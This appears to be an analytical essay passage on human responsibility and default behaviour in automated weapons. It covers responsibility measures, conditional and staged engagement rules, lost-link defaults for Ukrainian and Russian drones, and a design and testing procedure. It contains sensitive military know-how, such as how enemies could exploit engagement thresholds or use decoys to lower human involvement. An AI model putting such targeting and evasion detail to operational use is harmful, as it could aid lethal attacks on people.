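*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel. Sensors on 30 milk containers send an alert when a container is empty, and the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor wrongly reports that a container is empty. If the operator flushes it, the milk is ruined. Before flushing, he can leave the control room for 15 minutes to look inside the container.

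The alert is right 99.975% of the time. Operators estimated that without it they could correctly tell whether a container was empty 90% of the time. If an operator thinks a container still has milk in it, the chance that the alert is right drops only to about 99.8%. A wrong flush costs 5,040 shekels on average, and an unnecessary inspection costs 750. Under the cost model, the operator should follow the alert whenever *q*, the probability that it is right, is above 5,040/5,790, or 0.87. That probability is far higher even when the operator doubts the alert, so the cheapest policy is to flush at every alert. An operator who follows this policy has a share of zero.

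Five employees then judged three imagined incidents. In one, the operator obeyed a false alert on a busy morning and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The factory's control-room operator thought the imagined operator bore little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer held him fully responsible. In another, he went to inspect a container and found that the alert was correct. The supervisor and the financial officer again held him responsible, this time for the cost of the delay, and so did a production worker.

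Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal, but the managers had a reasonable point that the calculation leaves out. In the first incident, the operator could have called the shift supervisor, who had filled the container only half an hour earlier. A full container usually lasts four hours. On the study's average figures, obeying a doubtful alert has an expected loss of about 11 shekels, so the call would have been worthwhile if it settled the matter and cost less than that. A zero share means that the operator added nothing under the model's best policy, but he may still have had a better option in the real control room.

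### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, ran two experiments with students at Tel Aviv University to test whether people behave as the model predicts. Each student played a factory inspector who had to accept or reject items shown as rectangles. Defective items tended to be longer, but their lengths overlapped with those of good items. A red or green light showed the software's classification. Students gained one point for a correct answer, lost one point for rejecting a good item, and lost two points for accepting a defective one.

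In the first experiment, Douer and Meyer had 60 participants work with both an accurate and a less accurate system, and made the rectangles easier to tell apart for half of the participants. In the second, 30 students with the harder rectangles used two accurate systems. One gave errors the same relative weight as the students did, while the other gave so much weight to avoiding missed defects that only about half of its red lights were correct.

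| Student's own accuracy | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate, many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

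The model predicted the pattern well except in one situation, where it failed badly in both experiments. Students who were poor judges should have left almost everything to an accurate system, but they contributed nearly half of the outcome. They overestimated their own ability, and their greater involvement made the decisions worse than if they had followed the light.

The students' feelings of responsibility broadly matched their measured contribution, but depended more on how good the system seemed than on what they had contributed. Naval officers might therefore feel less responsible when a system has an excellent reputation, even if they still influence many of its decisions. The experiments are only weak evidence for that, because mistakes in judging the rectangles harmed nobody. They also don't test acting or withholding by default, since the students had to click on an answer in every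 trial.

### What an inquiry would need to know

The ResQu share is an average over many decisions, whereas an inquiry usually has to judge one. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two measures for a single decision a person has made. The first compares how much the person's information and the machine's each contributed to the best estimate of the situation. The second compares the expected value of the person's choice with that of the best choice available at the time.

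In Douer and Meyer's example, one object in five is a real signal, and the machine classifies an object as a signal. On that evidence alone, the probability that the object is a real signal is 72%. The person's own observation alone would put it at 1%. Together they give about 8%, so the person rejects the machine's classification, which turns out to be correct. By Douer and Meyer's measure, the person supplied 79% of the basis for the estimate, yet the rejection was still reasonable. Investigators who knew only about the machine's warning and the bad result would probably have blamed the person.

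To make this calculation, investigators need to know what the person could see, what the machine reported, how often it was wrong, how common real targets were and how bad each error would have been. A log of button presses contains almost none of this. The records they need also depend on whether the system acts or withholds by default.

| Question | Approval gate | Veto window |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to act? | The person who approved | The person on watch, with their written duty to intervene |
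| What did they know? | The display and other evidence at the time of approval | The same, with proof that the warning appeared |
| Did they have time? | Time between the proposal and the approval | Length of the window, minus any delay in the link |
| What did they do? | Approved, rejected or let the proposal expire | Vetoed, deliberately let it run or gave no input |
| Who set the conditions? | Whoever set the target criteria and the reviewers' workload | Whoever switched on automatic mode and set its limits |

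Douer and Meyer count the human contribution as zero when a machine alone determines the action, as when a car brakes before the driver is involved. That is fair to an officer who had half a second to intervene, but less suitable for one who had two minutes, understood the warning and did nothing, because the inquiry has to judge her failure to act. A button marked "seen, let it run" would at least distinguish a deliberate decision not to intervene from silence. Pressing it would take some of her attention, so the button suits a window of minutes better than one of seconds.

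The setting must also be recorded, as the unresolved question about the Patriot battery that hit the Tornado shows. The log should include every change of mode, who ordered it, the software version and the error rates known at the time. Investigators should be able to get a copy from outside the unit they are investigating.

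## Can one system use both defaults?

One system can use both defaults, choosing between them according to the target, the time remaining or the state of the radio link. Designers have good reason to want this flexibility, because a setting that suits a sea-skimming missile may be terrible for an unidentified aircraft. The silence test still applies to each object at any given moment, because the system either acts or waits if nobody responds, but the answer can differ from one object to the next. An inquiry into a wrongful attack needs to establish which default was in force, and this variation makes that harder.

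### Waiting until a condition holds

A system with a *conditional default* withholds until the situation meets preset conditions, then acts. These conditions may concern the time to impact, the class of object, or its position inside a defended zone. Aegis doctrine statements are an example.

Suppose the warship in the earlier examples fires without approval only if all of these hold (the figures are invented):

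- The object is heading for the ship at more than 250 metres per second.
- It is flying below 50 metres.
- It is within 30 km.
- The last useful moment to launch an interceptor has arrived.

In every other case the ship waits for an officer to decide. A missile flying at 900 metres per second and a height of 5 metres leaves the officer about 12 seconds, as in the earlier time budget. She can approve the interceptor launch early or reject it. If she does neither, the interceptor launches when the 12 seconds end, so for this object the rule works as a veto window.

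Now suppose a light aircraft approaches at 100 metres per second and a height of 1,000 metres, and appears on the console when it is 40 km away. With the same launcher and interceptor, the last useful moment comes more than five minutes later, when the aircraft is a little under 6 km away. The officer has time to call the pilot by radio, check the civil air routes and ask a colleague. If she never responds, the system doesn't launch, because the aircraft is too slow and too high for launching to be the default.

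The conditions have to apply together. If time were the only condition, the ship would also fire at the light aircraft once the last useful moment came. Patriot's software labelled the British Tornado an anti-radiation missile, so a system whose rule relied on that label would have fired at it. Speed and height are harder to get wrong than such a label, although a friendly fighter flying fast and low towards the ship would still meet every condition here.

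Engineers decide which measurements the rule can use, and commanders set the values. An enemy who learns those values can attack with slow drones at 60 metres, which the ship leaves to a busy officer, or send cheap, fast decoys to use up its interceptors. Commanders could change the values often, or require approval after a certain number of automatic shots. Requiring approval would conserve interceptors, but the enemy could then try to trigger that limit.

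Ukraine applies different defaults to different missions. Its Octopus interceptor drones can destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. Its Avengers software, which finds targets for attack, identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and people validate them. If each took five minutes to check, six people would have to be checking at all times. Human validation may therefore fail through overload, even though the division between the two missions is sensible.

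### A dial for risk

In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College propose a finer adjustment for strikes on ground targets. They worry that software could find thousands of possible targets in satellite images within seconds and leave them in a queue for analysts to recheck. They would have a controller determine how many steps a person must verify for each target, based on the software's confidence in its identification and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial.

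Nine rules cover the combinations of low, moderate and high confidence and tolerance. The controller sets human involvement to its maximum when both are low and to its minimum when both are high. It uses *fuzzy logic*, in which a value can belong partly to two categories, so human involvement doesn't jump at a cut-off.

In their example, a risk tolerance of 33 out of 100 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 counts as half moderate and half high. Four rules then apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Minimum involvement scores 0, moderate 0.5 and maximum 1. If three rules gave moderate involvement and one gave maximum, the weighted average would be 0.625, which means moderate involvement because it falls between 0.25 and 0.75.

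With maximum human involvement, a person verifies every step. With minimum involvement, software detects the target, picks the weapon and estimates the risk to bystanders and friendly troops, and a person gives only the final authorisation. Moderate involvement is the same as the minimum, except that if the confidence or the risk estimate misses a strict threshold, a person must inspect that output.

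In this design, no strike goes ahead without explicit approval, but a target can reach the last officer before anyone has looked at it. Lowrance and colleagues defend skipping the earlier checks partly on the ground that this officer will make the final decision. She may assume that somebody has already checked the target, so her screen should at least show when nobody has.

The confidence score is also an unreliable basis for deciding how much human involvement is needed. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the example of a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95% confidence when the enemy has set out cardboard cut-outs of wheels to fool it. A decoy that convincing would cause the fuzzy controller to reduce human involvement. Lowrance and colleagues report no test results and leave experiments to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the controller speeds up targeting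 safely.

### Five seconds

In 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) instead asked Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the requirement when a mission made that necessary, but would have to notify Congress. Time-critical defences would be exempt. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* names Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles by destroying incoming rockets and missiles within milliseconds, and systems that shoot down artillery and mortar shells.

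The figure comes mainly from research on drivers who take back control of an automated car. Drivers with less than about three seconds can't form even a minimal picture of the situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. For the upper limit, ARI cites research in which position updates delayed by about ten seconds made combat identification significantly less effective. This is a poor comparison because a soldier whose map is ten seconds old has worse information, while an officer who thinks for ten seconds can watch a display that keeps updating.

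Five seconds may be enough time to react but not to verify. The NASA pilots usually managed to click "accept" or "reject" within that time. A driver can see the road directly, but an officer may need a second sensor, a radio call or a recent photograph to find out whether the display itself is wrong. ARI accepts that time is not enough without training and displays that show the basis for a recommendation. It also concedes that its minimum time would not by itself have fixed the problem in the Tornado case, where it says the operator had less than ten seconds. According to the British account, the crew had about one minute. If that is right, the crew had time to check but didn't, and setting a minimum time can't solve that problem.

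The rule would also have little effect on planned strikes. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender would have taken four times as long as the rule requires. It would matter most for weapons that could otherwise attack people or vehicles within a second or two of finding them.

ARI doesn't make it entirely clear what the weapon should do if the officer hasn't responded after five seconds. It calls for semi-autonomous operation as the baseline, which suggests that the weapon must wait for approval. But a weapon that paused for five seconds and then fired would also meet the required delay. A law would need to specify the default as well as the delay.

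### Deciding in advance

When there is no time to decide during an attack, a commander can set limits on area, time and target type beforehand. The weapon then acts by default inside those limits and withholds outside them, much as under the American directive.

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist who uses Australia as her case study, proposes a formal document for this purpose called an *advance control directive*. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would accept or refuse if they could no longer decide. A commander would prepare the document with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would rehearse the mission at a speed people can follow, which would be slower than real time for a cyber defence that reacts very quickly and faster for an underwater drone that does almost nothing for long periods.

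The directive would then describe the system, the conditions it needs, the missions it may carry out and the laws that apply. It would also set out the commander's goals and acceptable risks, who is responsible for what, the safety procedures, how to recover a damaged machine, and the records the machine must keep. Devitt argues that a state that thinks a weapon is justified should have to write down why and within what limits. She doesn't argue that any particular weapon is justified.

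Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging. A lot of evidence suggests that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and patients can't foresee every combination of circumstances. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be restricted to a few functions and won't change its mind. But a doctor who sees that an old directive fits a new illness badly can ask the family, while a weapon in an unforeseen situation may carry on as before. Devitt offers no trial of the idea, so we can only guess at its value in war.

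Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 is an example of authority given in advance under favourable conditions. Ukrainian forces had hidden the drones in trucks near the bases. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, Ukraine said that drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads armed automatically when they detected targets. Parked military aircraft on a known base are a very narrow class of target.

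The rule for when a system stops attacking needs as much care as the rule for when it starts. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones* describes a group of drones whose software determines when each bomber acts, based on its distance from the target, battery power and munitions. The drones attack until the software detects that the target has been destroyed. If it failed to detect this, they could still be bombing the wreck when rescuers arrived. A fixed limit on time or munitions would stop them whether or not the software had detected the target's destruction.

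### Preparing while waiting

In *staged action*, the system carries out reversible steps by default, such as tracking and aiming, but waits for approval before taking the irreversible step. If the warship readies its launcher while the officer is still thinking, she has about 14 seconds to decide instead of 12. The gain would be larger for a strike that takes an hour to prepare.

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes footage of the pilot's screen for a small Ukrainian drone that uses this arrangement. The screen first shows that the drone is awaiting confirmation of a target. About six seconds later, the drone has locked on, the word "Aim" has changed to "Attacking", and the drone flies to the target without further input.

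Staging fails if a preparatory step is also the last approval. In 2003, the order that made the Patriot launchers ready also let the automatic mode fire. The controls for preparing and firing therefore have to be separate in every mode. Some steps also seem reversible only to the side taking them. A pilot who detects a fire-control radar pointing at his aircraft can't know that an officer on the ship has yet to approve firing, and he may shoot first.

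An abort command can keep an engagement reversible after launch. Patriot crews can destroy their own missile in flight, and a drone can break off its dive. But this works only while the operator can still send commands to the weapon.

### When the link fails

In Ukraine, operators often can't reach their drones because both armies jam the radio links. In a 2024 Reuters report carried by The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official said that most units flying first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, hit their targets only 30% to 50% of the time. For new pilots, the rate could be as low as 10%. The official named jamming as the main problem and predicted a hit rate of about 80% with AI, but had an interest in the technology's success.

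Since then, drones that finish an attack on their own have spread quickly. The newsletter Trench Art dates their large-scale use to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for fixed-wing ones. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, judged that Russian jamming had not kept pace by mid-2026.

Operators still usually pick the target. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* relays a Business Insider interview with Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment. He said the operator identifies the target by eye and marks it, and the software then tracks it. If the link drops, the drone continues to the marked target. The link can drop because of jamming or because a steep dive makes the drone's antenna lose its satellite connection.

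A New York Times report in the AI Incident Database describes one such attack. Jamming had already defeated drones flown by human pilots, so a Ukrainian crew tried a Bumblebee, an AI-guided model. One soldier checked the camera image against a digital map and agreed that they had the right building. The pilot then flipped a switch and gave up control. The drone lost its signal on the way down but kept going and hit an outer wall. It was unclear whether the explosion harmed any Russian soldiers.

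| Drone | While the link works | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary first-person-view drone | The pilot steers to the target | It often crashes or misses |
| Drone with target lock | The operator chooses the target | It continues to the target already chosen |
| KrattWorks drone, according to IEEE Spectrum | Depends on the mission | It can return home or fly on until satellite navigation works again |
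| Russian AI version of the Molniya | It has no control link | It finds and attacks a target by itself |

The two middle rows show different responses to the same kind of failure. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that has lost track of its position but may not have started an attack, so returning home is an option.

The default on lost contact can matter more than the one in normal use. Suppose operators approve 100 targets, one per drone, and jamming then cuts the link to 60 of the drones. In 5% of attacks, with or without a link, something changes after approval that would make the operator abort, such as a civilian car stopping beside the target. Operators abort 2 of the 40 attacks where the link still works. Of the 60 drones without a link, 3 should stop and 57 should continue. A default of continuing causes 3 false engagements,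 and a default of breaking off causes 57 missed ones. All of these errors come from the lost-contact default, even though a person approved every target. Continuing does less harm unless a false engagement is more than 19 times as bad as a missed one.

Jamming defeats a drone that breaks off its attack when it loses contact with its operator. If the drone is designed to continue instead, jamming only prevents the operator from calling off the attack. Soldiers who jam a drone near a town without knowing which kind it is could therefore make matters worse for civilians.

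The calculation assumes that a person chose the target shortly before contact failed, which isn't true of the Molniya in the last row. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that this version carries only a camera and a computer, which it uses to navigate, search for a target and make the final attack. It has no control antenna, so nobody can approve or stop an attack after launch.

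On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone guided entirely by an experimental AI system killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. Somebody may have chosen petrol stations as targets, or the software may have made a mistake. In either case, a working abort command would have given a person one more chance to prevent the deaths.

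Ukraine may have tried something similar. Drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy claimed that drones in a test had full authority to select and kill targets without human oversight, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Kyiv has not confirmed this and officially says it fields no such systems. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also found that Ukrainian systems typically don't find, select and engage targets independently. A designer would most want to know how often drones hit the wrong target after losing contact, but neither army appears to publish that figure.

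### A procedure for designers

Under the American directive, designers largely decide how a system responds to lost contact, so they need a method for choosing that response along with the other defaults. The following procedure uses a drone with target lock as an example.

1. **List the irreversible steps.** For the drone, these are arming the warhead and diving past the height at which it can still pull up. Searching and tracking are reversible.
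2. **Divide the cases.** For each irreversible step, separate the kinds of target and estimate how much time a person has, how much she needs, how often unanswered proposals are valid, and how bad each error would be. A tank in a field and a van in a town shouldn't share an entry.
3. **Choose the default on silence for each case, and name its owner.** The Cipher Brief recommends a short statement for every type of mission that explains where the human sits, why, and what the choice gives up in speed, survivability and escalation risk. It should also name the officer who can change the setting.
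4. **Choose the default on doubt.** The designer must decide what happens when the drone's camera is blocked or two sensors disagree. If the system can't tell whether a condition for automatic action holds, it should treat the condition as unmet.
5. **Set limits.** These cover the area, the time, the types of target and the number of attacks. An approval should expire too. The drone might continue for ten seconds after losing contact but break off after that, because the scene may have changed.
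6. **Choose the default on lost contact separately for each stage.** Before the operator has chosen a target, the drone could return home. After the lock, it could continue until the approval expires.
7. **Show the operator the current default.** The screen should display what will happen if she does nothing, and when. Preparing and firing should need different controls.

The designer then has to test whether the system follows these choices. To test silence, the operator stops responding at each stage without warning, and the testers compare the result with the written default. To test overload, they send more proposals than the crew can review, including some known to be wrong, and record timeouts separately from decisions. To test lost contact, they cut the link before the lock, just after it and during the dive. They should also restore the link at awkward moments, since the drone might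 act on an "approve" message that arrives late.

Testers should also combine these failures, because an attack that overwhelms a crew may well come with jamming. Another team, knowing all the conditions, should play the enemy and look for objects that fall just inside or outside them. Even if 300 independent trials produce no wrongful attack, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. Testers also need to repeat the trials after each update to the recognition software.
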